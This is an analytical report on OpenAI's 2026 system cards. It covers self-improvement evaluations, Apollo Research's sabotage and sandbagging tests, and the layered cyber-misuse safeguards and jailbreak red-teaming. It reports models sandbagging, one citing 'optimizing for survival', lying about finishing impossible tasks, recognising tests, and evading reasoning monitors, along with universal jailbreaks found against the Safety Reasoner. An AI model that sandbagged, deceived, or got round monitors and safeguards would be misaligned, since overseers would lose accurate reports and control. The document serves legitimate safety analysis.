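In March, OpenAI made a stronger claim than it had in February, writing that GPT-5.4 Thinking, like its predecessors, did not have "a plausible chance" of reaching High. When OpenAI first published the GPT-5.5 card in April, the sentence that ruled out High still named GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI corrected the error online, and it did no harm, but it suggests that the company reused the wording from card to card with little thought.

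The July tests were a real improvement. OpenAI wanted realistic tasks that a model has to carry through from beginning to end, and kept the set of 41 research bugs alongside four others:

- In KernelGen, the model writes and speeds up kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a processor, for OpenAI's own hardware.
- In NanoGPT, it gets one processor and has to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast.
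- In PostTrainBench Lite, it has five hours to improve an existing model at a particular task. It has to choose the data and the training method itself.
- The revised MLE-Bench has 72 problems, some of them from competitions held in 2025 and 2026.

NanoGPT has a human benchmark, which OpenAI-Proof Q&A lacked. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on PostTrainBench Lite but often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and could not reliably design a complete training procedure for different models and goals. It also improved substantially on NanoGPT, though OpenAI cautioned that success with a small model doesn't show that it could run training at the scale of OpenAI's largest models. These weaknesses are a better argument against High than a score of 5.8 percent on a flawed test, because they show which parts of a research engineer's job the model couldn't yet do.

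OpenAI also reported that METR, an outside organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. However, that judgment concerns the Critical level and doesn't establish whether the model reaches High.

By September, OpenAI's models had come closer to the High threshold on research debugging. OpenAI reported that Astra fixed 32 of the 41 bugs, or 78.05 percent, compared with about half for GPT-5.5 in April. It said Astra's score was still below its indicative threshold for High, which must therefore be at least 33 bugs, or about 80 percent. A model could reach the threshold by fixing one or two more bugs than Astra, although OpenAI would also weigh the other tests.

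None of the five tests measures how much faster OpenAI's researchers work, so in September there was still a gap between the framework's definition and the evidence. Meanwhile, OpenAI had given its models a larger part in making new ones. In February, a model had helped its developers find bugs in a training run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra, seven months later, was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training. That kind of change should count toward a threshold defined by impact, even if a test made up of 41 bugs can't detect it.

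## Apollo Research's tests for sabotage and sandbagging

The low scores behind OpenAI's self-improvement rating are evidence of limited ability only if the model was trying to do well. Before the launch, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, tested GPT-5.3-Codex for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and measured how well it could sabotage AI research. Both are tests for tendencies or abilities that could contribute to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

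Capability is what a model can do when told to, and propensity is what it tends to do unasked. Testers measure capability by giving the model an instruction and scoring the result. They measure propensity by setting up a situation in which the model could misbehave and watching what it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no sabotage by GPT-5 or three of Anthropic's Claude models when they worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. That result doesn't show how much damage those models could do if told to.

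Most of the public information about Apollo Research's results for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from OpenAI's summary in the system card. *Scheming research*, a web page listing Apollo's work, has one sentence of findings on the model, covering only its capability for sabotage. Apollo is an outside tester but has close ties to OpenAI, because the two have also worked together on training models not to scheme.

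### Sabotage on instruction

Apollo told the model to corrupt another AI model by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen data). The goal might be to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), to make the other model underperform on tests, or to set up a way of hiding messages in ordinary text. The tasks were short, varied in difficulty and ran in a sandbox.

GPT-5.3-Codex had a mean best-of-10 score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The score is the highest of a model's ten attempts at each task, averaged over all tasks. A model that scored 1 on one attempt and 0 on the other nine would get 1 for that task, although its average would be 0.1.

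The 0.88 is a best-of-10 score, so a typical attempt by GPT-5.3-Codex was less successful. In April, OpenAI gave average scores of 0.61 and 0.55 for the two strongest older versions in Apollo's comparison, without naming them. GPT-5.4 Thinking had averaged 0.56 in March, close to the lower score, so the 0.61 probably belongs to GPT-5.3-Codex. If so, GPT-5.3-Codex led GPT-5.4 Thinking by about 0.05 on average, compared with 0.14 on best-of-10. Apollo's description of the scores as "near-perfect" fits only the best attempts. In a real company, a saboteur might not get ten tries, because a failed attempt can leave traces.

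Apollo also found that the model outperformed expert machine-learning practitioners. The card doesn't say how many experts took part or whether they, like the model, had ten attempts. If they had only one, the comparison favours the model.

### Misbehaviour without instruction

The propensity results were more reassuring. Apollo looked for covert action, which it defines as misrepresenting, leaving out or concealing information that users or developers would consider important. It found low but nonzero rates, comparable to those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

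Later cards give a better idea of what "low" means. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking behaved deceptively about 1 percent of the time when Apollo did not push it towards a goal, a rate it called comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex's. But when Apollo gave GPT-5.3-Codex an impossible programming task, a situation programmers might well encounter, the model lied about having completed it in 10 percent of samples.

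GPT-5.3-Codex also sometimes sandbagged on knowledge questions, for example in biology or chemistry. In some of these cases, Apollo had not given it any goal that a low score would help it achieve. Apollo documented reasoning in which the model wrote about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

GPT-5 had done something similar in 2025. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes that model sandbagging to keep capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo found that the goals in a model's instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved. Sandbagging without such a goal is more worrying for a developer, because it could also happen in ordinary capability tests, which don't include one, and testers couldn't prevent it by changing the instructions to remove a goal.

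The phrase about survival is weak evidence that the model has a lasting wish to survive. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that try to avoid being switched off, and this one may have been repeating that pattern. A deliberately wrong answer still lowers the score, whatever the reason for it. The more important gap is that OpenAI didn't publish how often the model sandbagged. In March, it reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking's accuracy fell by six percentage points when Apollo gave it an incentive to do badly. OpenAI described this drop as similar to that of earlier models.

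### Foreign words in the reasoning

Apollo could see the remark about survival because the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. In GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55 percent of the tokens in this reasoning were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the share for GPT-5 (0.016 percent) and 46 times the share for a version of GPT-5.2 (0.012 percent). OpenAI later reported that 29.5 percent of GPT-5.3-Codex's samples contained such multilingual anomalies. A count based on script misses foreign words written in the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish ones.

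People and automated monitors read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour that doesn't show in its actions or final answer. In its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI found that monitors with access to the reasoning were much more informative than those with access only to actions. If training makes the reasoning harder to read, developers lose some of that advantage.

The foreign words probably made GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning only slightly harder to read. Apollo found that they often made sense in place of an English word, so a reader who knows the language can still follow the argument. They were also more common when the reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops, which looks more like a side effect of training than an attempt to hide anything. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the anomalies appeared in only 0.5 percent of samples.

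### Could sandbagging have lowered the self-improvement scores?

If a model sandbags, OpenAI's framework calls for either a test that overcomes the sandbagging or a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. The February card describes neither for the two self-improvement tests. OpenAI reports the model's results and concludes that it can rule out High capability.

OpenAI's rule of counting refusals as successes doesn't correct for sandbagging, because a sandbagging model gives a wrong answer, which still counts as a failure. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI already treated the model as High, so sandbagging could have affected the outcome only by hiding Critical capability. But in self-improvement, OpenAI based its lower rating entirely on the model's low scores.

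In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, raised the possibility of sandbagging and did not find Apollo's report reassuring.

OpenAI has a possible defence. The framework defines sandbagging as a significant departure from real performance that undermines the validity of a test, and occasional wrong answers on biology questions may not qualify. But OpenAI doesn't make that argument in the card, and it could have supported it with a simple calculation. If a model deliberately fails a share *q* of the tasks it could otherwise complete, then

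true score = observed score / (1 − *q*)

If GPT-5.3-Codex had deliberately failed one in ten of the tasks it could do, its true scores would have been about 65 percent on Monorepo-Bench, where it scored a little under 59, and 6.4 percent on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, where it scored 5.8. For a true score of 80 percent on Monorepo-Bench, it would have had to deliberately fail more than a quarter of the tasks it could do, and for 50 percent on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, almost nine in ten. Nothing in Apollo's published results suggests sandbagging on that scale.

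Some later evidence also suggests that models sandbag less readily on programming than on knowledge questions. In tests published in September, OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform, and it did so on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge but not on Monorepo-Bench. Sandbagging therefore probably didn't change GPT-5.3-Codex's rating. OpenAI should still have shown how it had ruled this out, since it had a report of sandbagging and a rule for dealing with it.

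An upper bound on a model's capabilities can also come from evidence other than its own test scores. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated how capable OpenAI's best systems might be within six months, then asked whether those systems would be dangerous enough to matter. It based the estimate on the trend across earlier models and on experience of their effects, so one model holding back on a test would have had little influence on the result.

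### When inability is no longer a safe assumption

The sabotage score affects a different kind of safety claim a developer can make, that a model is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. OpenAI's framework allows this argument under the name "lack of autonomous capability". The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to work out what the model would choose to do.

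In November, Apollo judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, and in December it reached the same verdict on GPT-5.2. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.3-Codex contains no such verdict. Apollo noted that the model's gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on inability, as its two earlier verdicts had.

In the same passage, OpenAI replied that the tests used short tasks in a simple simulated setting and that Apollo had explicitly told the model to do harm. The tests did not directly measure whether the model could conceal sabotage, evade detection or succeed under realistic monitoring. This is a fair description of the limits, because corrupting a model in a sandbox is much easier than corrupting a company's research without its engineers noticing.

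But the reply doesn't restore the argument from inability, which depends on evidence that the model would fail. If nobody has tested concealment, we don't know whether the model would fail at it, and OpenAI treated a similar uncertainty in cybersecurity as a reason for caution. The card contains little evidence on this, and it is mixed. In the Cyber Range scenario about avoiding detection, the model covered its tracks, but only while a mistake by OpenAI made that possible.

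Apollo's sabotage result is also relevant to another of the framework's Research Categories, undermining safeguards. If a High model shows an ability or tendency to undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are adequate despite this. OpenAI put all of Apollo's findings under sandbagging and didn't explain in the card whether the sabotage result triggered this requirement.

### Apollo's results for later models

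If a model may be capable of harm, the case for its safety depends more on evidence that it won't misbehave or that someone would catch it. OpenAI cited its internal monitoring as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. Later models sandbagged less on Apollo's tests.

| Model | Sabotage, best of ten | Sabotage, average | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
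| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Probably 0.61 | Sometimes, even without a goal |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.74 | 0.56 | Only when given a goal |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.67 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | No drop in accuracy when given an incentive |

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tests of this kind. In one of them, Apollo gave it a reason to score below 50 percent, and it scored 99.6 percent. But in 52 percent of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that this might be a test of its alignment. Some samples named sandbagging as the subject, which none did when Apollo removed the incentive. The model may have become more honest, or it may have recognised the test. It also lied about the impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, more often than GPT-5.3-Codex did.

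Across Apollo's tests, a pre-release version of GPT-5.3-Codex showed awareness of being tested in 11.7 percent of samples, and GPT-5.5 did so in 22.1 percent. In July, OpenAI reported 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The second figure is almost double the earlier one for GPT-5.5, so the method or the mix of tests had evidently changed. Apollo cautioned that the lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that the model noticed tests less often or that it mentioned them less often.

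Apollo's overall verdicts on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also gave weaker assurance than the ones it issued in late 2025. It found no evidence that either model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models, but those earlier models included GPT-5.3-Codex, which had prompted the warning about inability.

By September, sandbagging had also become harder to detect. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on Monorepo-Bench and hide it, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught none of the cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. Transformer, a news site covering AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on some safety-related tasks.

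## The safeguards against misuse and how they held up in testing

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, which committed it to stopping people from using the model for seriously harmful attacks. This is difficult mainly because attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in some code, either to fix the code or to attack a system that runs it. OpenAI therefore let the model help with most security work, monitored how people used it, and asked frequent users of its riskier skills to prove who they were.

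### Three levels of risk

OpenAI designed the safeguards around what it calls frontier cyber operations. These are long, coordinated campaigns, often using custom-made tools, for purposes such as espionage, coercion or large-scale theft. It distinguishes them from ordinary cybercrime such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. OpenAI concluded that it should assess risk across whole campaigns rather than single actions, which helps explain why several safeguards apply to accounts rather than messages.

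For individual messages, it uses a taxonomy based on the idea of dual use, meaning that something is useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Level | What it covers | How OpenAI trained the model to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual-use | Legitimate or educational security work that somebody could misuse | Help fully |
| High-risk dual-use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by agents, large-scale scanning, or attack tools aimed at hardened systems, but with no theft or damage | Give a partial answer that leaves out the risky details |
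| Harmful action | Unauthorised or destructive acts against other people's systems, such as running malware or stealing passwords or data | Refuse or steer away |

The middle level is the most difficult to handle because it covers both the normal work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, and the work a serious attacker would need help with.

### One request, layer by layer

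Suppose a user asks GPT-5.3-Codex to write an exploit for a complicated flaw in a server program, without saying whose server they want to use it on. OpenAI would probably class this request as high-risk dual-use. The model's training should lead it to explain the flaw and how to fix it, but not to provide a working exploit.

OpenAI tested this training on difficult requests, some from real use and some synthetic. GPT-5.3-Codex followed the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.1-Thinking, and slightly less often than GPT-5.2-Thinking. In March, OpenAI reported scores of 0.866 for GPT-5.1-Thinking and 0.966 for GPT-5.2-Thinking on requests from real use. If the test was the same in February, GPT-5.3-Codex broke the policy in about 3 to 13 percent of these hard cases.

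While the model works, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. OpenAI set it to catch at least 90 percent of such content, so up to 10 percent never reaches the next stage. Much of what it misses probably mentions security only in passing.

Content that the classifier flags goes to the Safety Reasoner, a second model that assigns each user prompt, tool call and response to a category in the taxonomy. OpenAI can use the result to route the user's traffic to a weaker model, add to the account's record, or alert its investigators.

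The card doesn't name the weaker model, but a log that one user published shows GPT-5.2 answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2 below High. Rerouting lets a suspected user keep programming while losing access to the skills that worry OpenAI most.

It is hard to tell from the card whether our user would get the exploit. OpenAI describes a system that blocks high-risk dual-use content in real time, but also writes that logged-in users have High capabilities "by default", subject to monitoring. In March, OpenAI explained that for GPT-5.3-Codex it had used signals about the user, not the message, to decide whom to downgrade. A first request from an account with a clean record might therefore have gone through if the model's training didn't make it refuse.

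If the user keeps making such requests, the account accumulates strikes. Flagged sessions get a deeper automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, a human review. OpenAI can then warn the user, restrict access to the strongest models, or suspend or ban the account. Companies that build products on the API can attach an identifier to each customer, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole company.

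A defender who runs into these limits can join Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that OpenAI launched on the same day as the model. Individuals verify their identity, and businesses can request access for a whole team. Members can use high-risk dual-use capabilities for work such as penetration testing, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and reverse-engineering malware. Harmful actions are still forbidden, and a member who often asks for them can lose access. OpenAI also opened an invitation-only programme for researchers who need a more permissive model, and promised $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

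### The Safety Reasoner's accuracy

Several of these layers depend on the Safety Reasoner, so its errors matter. OpenAI tested it on examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand. Many were deliberately hard, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that had got past an earlier version and cases on the border between low and high risk.

The card reports the monitor's recall, the share of violating messages that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged messages that are violating. "Violating" means either high-risk dual-use or harmful. The last three columns apply these percentages to 1,000 flagged messages.

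| Type of message | Recall | Precision | Correct flags | False alarms | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 371 | 629 | About 106 |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 241 | 759 | About 30 |

Of the 1,000 flagged responses, 241 are actual violations. The monitor catches 88.8 percent of violations, so there were about 271 in total (241 / 0.888), and it missed about 30. OpenAI deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous messages.

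A campaign needs many violating responses, so missing 11 percent of them is less alarming than it would be if one were enough for a catastrophe. If the errors were independent, a user who obtained three violating responses would have only about a 0.14 percent chance of escaping notice (0.112³). But the errors probably aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a way past the monitor can use it again.

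Precision in ordinary use would differ for two reasons that work against each other. Most real messages are much easier to classify than these examples, which should reduce the share of innocent messages that the monitor flags. But violations are also much rarer. If a share *v* of messages violates the policy, the monitor has recall *R*, and it wrongly flags a share *F* of innocent messages, then

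precision = *vR* / (*vR* + (1 − *v*)*F*)

Suppose one response in 10,000 violates policy and the monitor wrongly flags one innocent response in 1,000. In a million responses, it would catch 89 of the 100 violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 8 percent. These two rates are invented, since OpenAI publishes neither, but they show how a monitor could be far more accurate on everyday messages than on the test set and still be wrong about most of the responses it flags.

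### The two red-teaming campaigns

OpenAI also had experts attack the Safety Reasoner for a total of 3,526 hours. In the first campaign, they looked for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that produce forbidden output across many requests. OpenAI gave them six test requests and counted a jailbreak as complete if it worked on all six and partial if it worked on at least four.

The testers spent 1,375 hours and submitted 21 attempts, of which six were complete jailbreaks and 14 were partial, or about one complete jailbreak every 229 hours. OpenAI said it would fix the jailbreaks but decided they should not block the launch, given their nature and the other layers of protection.

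In the second campaign, the testers looked for individual violating messages that the Safety Reasoner let through. They spent 2,151 hours and submitted 279 reports, of which OpenAI confirmed 132. A report counted only if two expert labellers agreed that the content broke the policy, so some of the other 147 may have been borderline cases rather than errors by the testers. OpenAI doesn't say how many violating messages the monitor stopped during the campaign, so readers can't calculate a miss rate.

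OpenAI concluded that the Safety Reasoner needed further hardening but that bypassing it took a high level of effort. The average of 229 hours overstates that effort for attackers able to run a frontier cyber operation, who are likely to be skilled. OpenAI observed that the more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while the less skilled groups spent longer and reported none.

The campaigns also used older models, beginning with GPT-5.2-Thinking in December and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January. OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration several times during the testing and later revised the policy that defines a violation. It expected a newer model to make little difference to the results. That is plausible for detecting forbidden content, but the same jailbreak could do more damage with a more capable model.

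A bigger difference is that during the tests the Safety Reasoner blocked everything it classed as high-risk or harmful, whereas at launch OpenAI relied on downgrading suspicious users. The tests therefore measured how hard the monitor was to fool, not how the whole product would respond to an attacker.

### The UK institute's jailbreak

The UK's AISI needed much less time, developing a universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. OpenAI had given it a model with the Safety Reasoner set to block forbidden content. The jailbreak needed only one user message and scored 0.778 pass@200 on forbidden requests supplied by OpenAI, meaning it would succeed on about 78 percent of them within 200 tries.

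The 200 tries make the result less severe than it sounds. If all the requests were equally hard, a success rate of about 0.75 percent per try would produce that score (1 − 0.9925²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78), and an attacker would fail more than a hundred times, on average, before succeeding once. Some requests were probably much easier than that and others impossible. Each failed attempt that the monitor catches also gives OpenAI a chance to notice the account. But software can make 200 attempts unattended, and ten hours is very little time for a criminal group or a government.

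### OpenAI's case for accepting the remaining risk

The Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI gives three main reasons in the card. It says that new universal jailbreaks will be hard to discover, and that users who succeed with one will still face detection and enforcement. If a jailbreak becomes public, OpenAI also expects to learn of it and fix it quickly, partly through a bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report flaws.

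It also lists the ways in which this could fail:

- so many false alarms could delay the discovery of a real attacker;
- a malicious person could pass the checks for trusted access;
- an attacker could divide a campaign into small steps that each look low-risk;
- the identity check could fail, or a banned user could return under another name;
- experts could disagree about how to classify borderline cases;
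- universal jailbreaks that nobody has found may still exist.

Mowshowitz objected to the word "may" in OpenAI's last point. He argued that if testers found six complete jailbreaks, many more certainly exist. He also thought that a company unable to stop one fixed prompt, found in ten hours, was far from ready for attacks that adapt over several steps. He believed OpenAI was counting on inconvenience and on the reluctance of highly skilled people to help attackers, though he acknowledged that this had worked so far.

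He is almost certainly right that more jailbreaks existed. Twenty of the 21 submissions worked at least in part, and AISI then found another jailbreak in little more than a working day, so the first of OpenAI's three reasons is weak. The third reason covers only jailbreaks that become public, but an attacker planning a serious operation would keep a jailbreak secret.

The remaining layers are detection and enforcement, and account-level enforcement starts largely with flags from the Safety Reasoner, the component that the jailbreaks defeated. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a campaign takes more than one forbidden answer, and that someone who works on an attack for weeks will give the monitor many chances to catch them. But an attacker who can reliably get past the monitor also avoids most of the flags that would lead to a ban. Because a failure in one layer makes a failure in the next more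 likely, the layers give much weaker protection than they would if they failed independently.

The card also gives no test results for this part of the system, although OpenAI's case depends on it most. OpenAI published figures for both classifiers and for the red-teaming, but none for how quickly it identifies a malicious account, how many banned users return, or how often an impostor passes the identity check.

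This design is particularly vulnerable to users who divide a campaign into small steps. OpenAI trained the model to help fully with low-risk requests, and the monitor doesn't flag them, so a user could get a lot of help without getting a strike. OpenAI calls this risk "under-studied". It had concluded that it should judge campaigns as a whole, but the accuracy figures it published are for individual prompts and responses.

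### Wrongly flagged users

The false alarms became visible soon after the launch. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2? (2026)*, a paying user reports that the model suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February, a week after its release. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was producing the answers, although Codex had given no notice of the change. The switch later happened again, even though the user had verified their identity.

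Another user complained on OpenAI's community forum that false cybersecurity triggers had locked people out of the model. In the same post, the user quoted a statement that OpenAI planned to notify rerouted users in all its Codex products and give them a link to Trusted Access. A commenter elsewhere said some of the false flags came from a bug that OpenAI had since fixed.

The bug may not explain all of them. In late February, a programmer reported repeated warnings of "high-risk cybersecurity activity" after asking GPT-5.3-Codex to restart some local programs and look through a database in their own project. Another user replied that they had the same problem. We can't tell from a handful of complaints how many people OpenAI wrongly flagged, but the complaints are consistent with a monitor that has low precision. OpenAI had warned on launch day that its safeguards might affect legitimate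 security work while it adjusted them.

One argument for rerouting people silently is that a weaker answer reveals less to an attacker than a refusal, which shows that the attempt has failed. But an attacker could have read the log just as this user did. An honest customer who didn't check it would have seen only that the product had got worse, and without a notice would have had no reason to appeal.

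In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user also objects to the remedy, which requires government identification and a selfie video, adding that "Paying $2400 a year is not enough".

### Changes to blocking and Trusted Access

OpenAI stopped rerouting within a month. When it released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March, it said it no longer downgraded the model for cybersecurity use and had developed blocks for individual messages. It applied these blocks to customers outside Trusted Access whose data it had agreed not to retain. For most others, it continued to monitor use and act against malicious accounts afterwards. The distinction makes sense because an account's history is hard to investigate without a record of it.

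The blocks are asynchronous. The check runs while the model is answering, so part of a forbidden response could reach the user before the block takes effect. A block is still fairer than silent rerouting in one respect, because the user can see that it has happened.

OpenAI expanded Trusted Access in April, announcing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it planned to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with additional tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work. In *14th April 2026*, an entry on his software blog, Willison (2026) reports that individuals verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes. He found OpenAI's announcement difficult to follow.

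By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for a demonstration exploit for a published vulnerability. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers defensive help. For a Trusted Access member, the same model writes the exploit and tests it on a deliberately vulnerable server, but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to a small group of users whom OpenAI vets more closely, will also run it against a live system.

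Stolen accounts became more valuable as OpenAI relaxed the restrictions on what members could do. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant login. This addressed a gap in the original design, since an identity check can't confirm that the person using an account is the one who opened it.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the current rules for API customers, which are stricter and more explicit. Approval for one service, Daybreak Blue, doesn't cover the specialist models, which require separate approval under Daybreak Red. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily withdraw a customer's access, and the customer can appeal to regain it before a seven-day period ends. If a company hasn't attached identifiers to its users, the whole company may lose access. OpenAI still warns that its systems may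 occasionally flag legitimate research.

### Tests of later safeguards

For GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI extended its blocks to cover large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the chaining of exploits, except for users with trusted access. AISI tested the new safeguards and found a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-turn agent tasks.

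AISI took less time to find a universal jailbreak in April than in February, and had a higher success rate. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the requests and the monitor had changed, but they give no sign that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. AISI could not confirm that they worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that its final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from a separate set of red-teaming campaigns. This is useful evidence that OpenAI had fixed the known weaknesses, but it does not show that a new search for jailbreaks would fail.

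By July, OpenAI was searching for jailbreaks on a much larger scale. For GPT-5.6, it spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single processor. It also planned to keep searching throughout the model's deployment and to reproduce, fix and retest each jailbreak that people reported. This is more realistic than relying on jailbreaks being hard to find, because it assumes that there will always be more. But someone who finds a jailbreak before OpenAI does and doesn't report it can still use it until OpenAI finds and fixes it.

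## Did the framework require safeguards against misalignment?

OpenAI built the safeguards described so far to stop people from misusing GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that is good at hacking could also do harm without a malicious user. This is most likely to happen inside OpenAI, where staff run the model on the company's code and computers. The system card gives the example of a model that tries to copy itself out of the company or sabotage OpenAI's research. Hacking skill would help such a model get past the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it.

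Critics said that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against this kind of misalignment, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the requirement covers only models that also have long-range autonomy, and that this model did not have it. The dispute is therefore about both the framework's wording and the model's capabilities.

### The disputed passages

Four passages in version 2 of the framework bear on the question.

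| Place in the framework | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High level: column describing the risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks |
| Cybersecurity, High level: column listing safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |
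| Research Categories, long-range autonomy: column headed "Potential response" | If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" |
| Appendix C.2: claims that can show a misaligned model won't cause severe harm | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" |

The safeguards column contains no reference to autonomy and no threshold for "large-scale" internal use. But OpenAI did not argue in the card that its own use was too small to qualify.

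Near the end of the card, OpenAI said in a note that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It wrote that readers could think a model with High cybersecurity capability needs these safeguards for any internal deployment, however little autonomy the model has. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model has both capabilities, and promised to make this clearer in future versions.

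The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, read the safeguards column to mean that a High rating in cybersecurity triggers the requirement by itself. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) gives the Midas Project's own account under the heading "Evading the rules", and reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the language unambiguous. The dispute had legal as well as reputational stakes for OpenAI, because California's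 SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the framework, under which OpenAI chooses each safeguard to block a particular route to severe harm. In the cybersecurity row, the only risk involving a misaligned model arises "in conjunction with" autonomy. If a model can't act for long without direction, there is arguably no such risk for misalignment safeguards to prevent.

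The entry for long-range autonomy in the Research Categories table makes this reading harder to defend. Taken literally, the entry would require a misalignment report for every model rated High in any category, including each model OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025. More probably, it describes what OpenAI would do after finding that a model had long-range autonomy. The neighbouring entry on undermining safeguards is written that way, since it refers to a "discovered" capability or propensity.

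But on OpenAI's reading, autonomy combined with any High rating already leads to a misalignment report, so the separate line in the cybersecurity row adds very little. On the critics' reading, the line makes cybersecurity the one category where a High rating alone is enough, which would also explain why the rows for biology and self-improvement have no such line. OpenAI could answer that the line turns a "potential" response into a firm one. This is possible, but it would be an odd way to draft a condition, because a reader has to find the condition in a different column.

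There is good evidence that the framework was ambiguous. Zach Stein-Perlman, a persistent critic of OpenAI's safety record, reviewed version 2 in April 2025, ten months before the question affected any release. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" require misalignment safeguards, and explained in a footnote that they might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. He had no reason to favour OpenAI. Calvin and Mowshowitz therefore probably overstated how clear the text is, even if theirs is the more natural reading.

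That timing also counts against OpenAI. An outsider had spotted the problem in the month the framework came out. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future", so it knew the framework's wording would soon matter. It could have amended the framework, which it has to review at least once a year. Instead it explained its intention in the system card of the first model that the wording affected. OpenAI has no good answer to the Midas Project's argument that, even if the rules were unclear, it should have clarified them before the release.

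### Lack of autonomy as an argument

OpenAI and its critics both treated autonomy as the condition that determined whether the framework required safeguards against misalignment, but Appendix C.2 suggests that autonomy has a different role.

The appendix sets out five claims that OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm:

- the model lacks the capability to carry out such tasks autonomously;
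- it reliably applies human values;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- human and automated oversight would detect and stop it;
- the system it runs in gives it no means of doing the harm.
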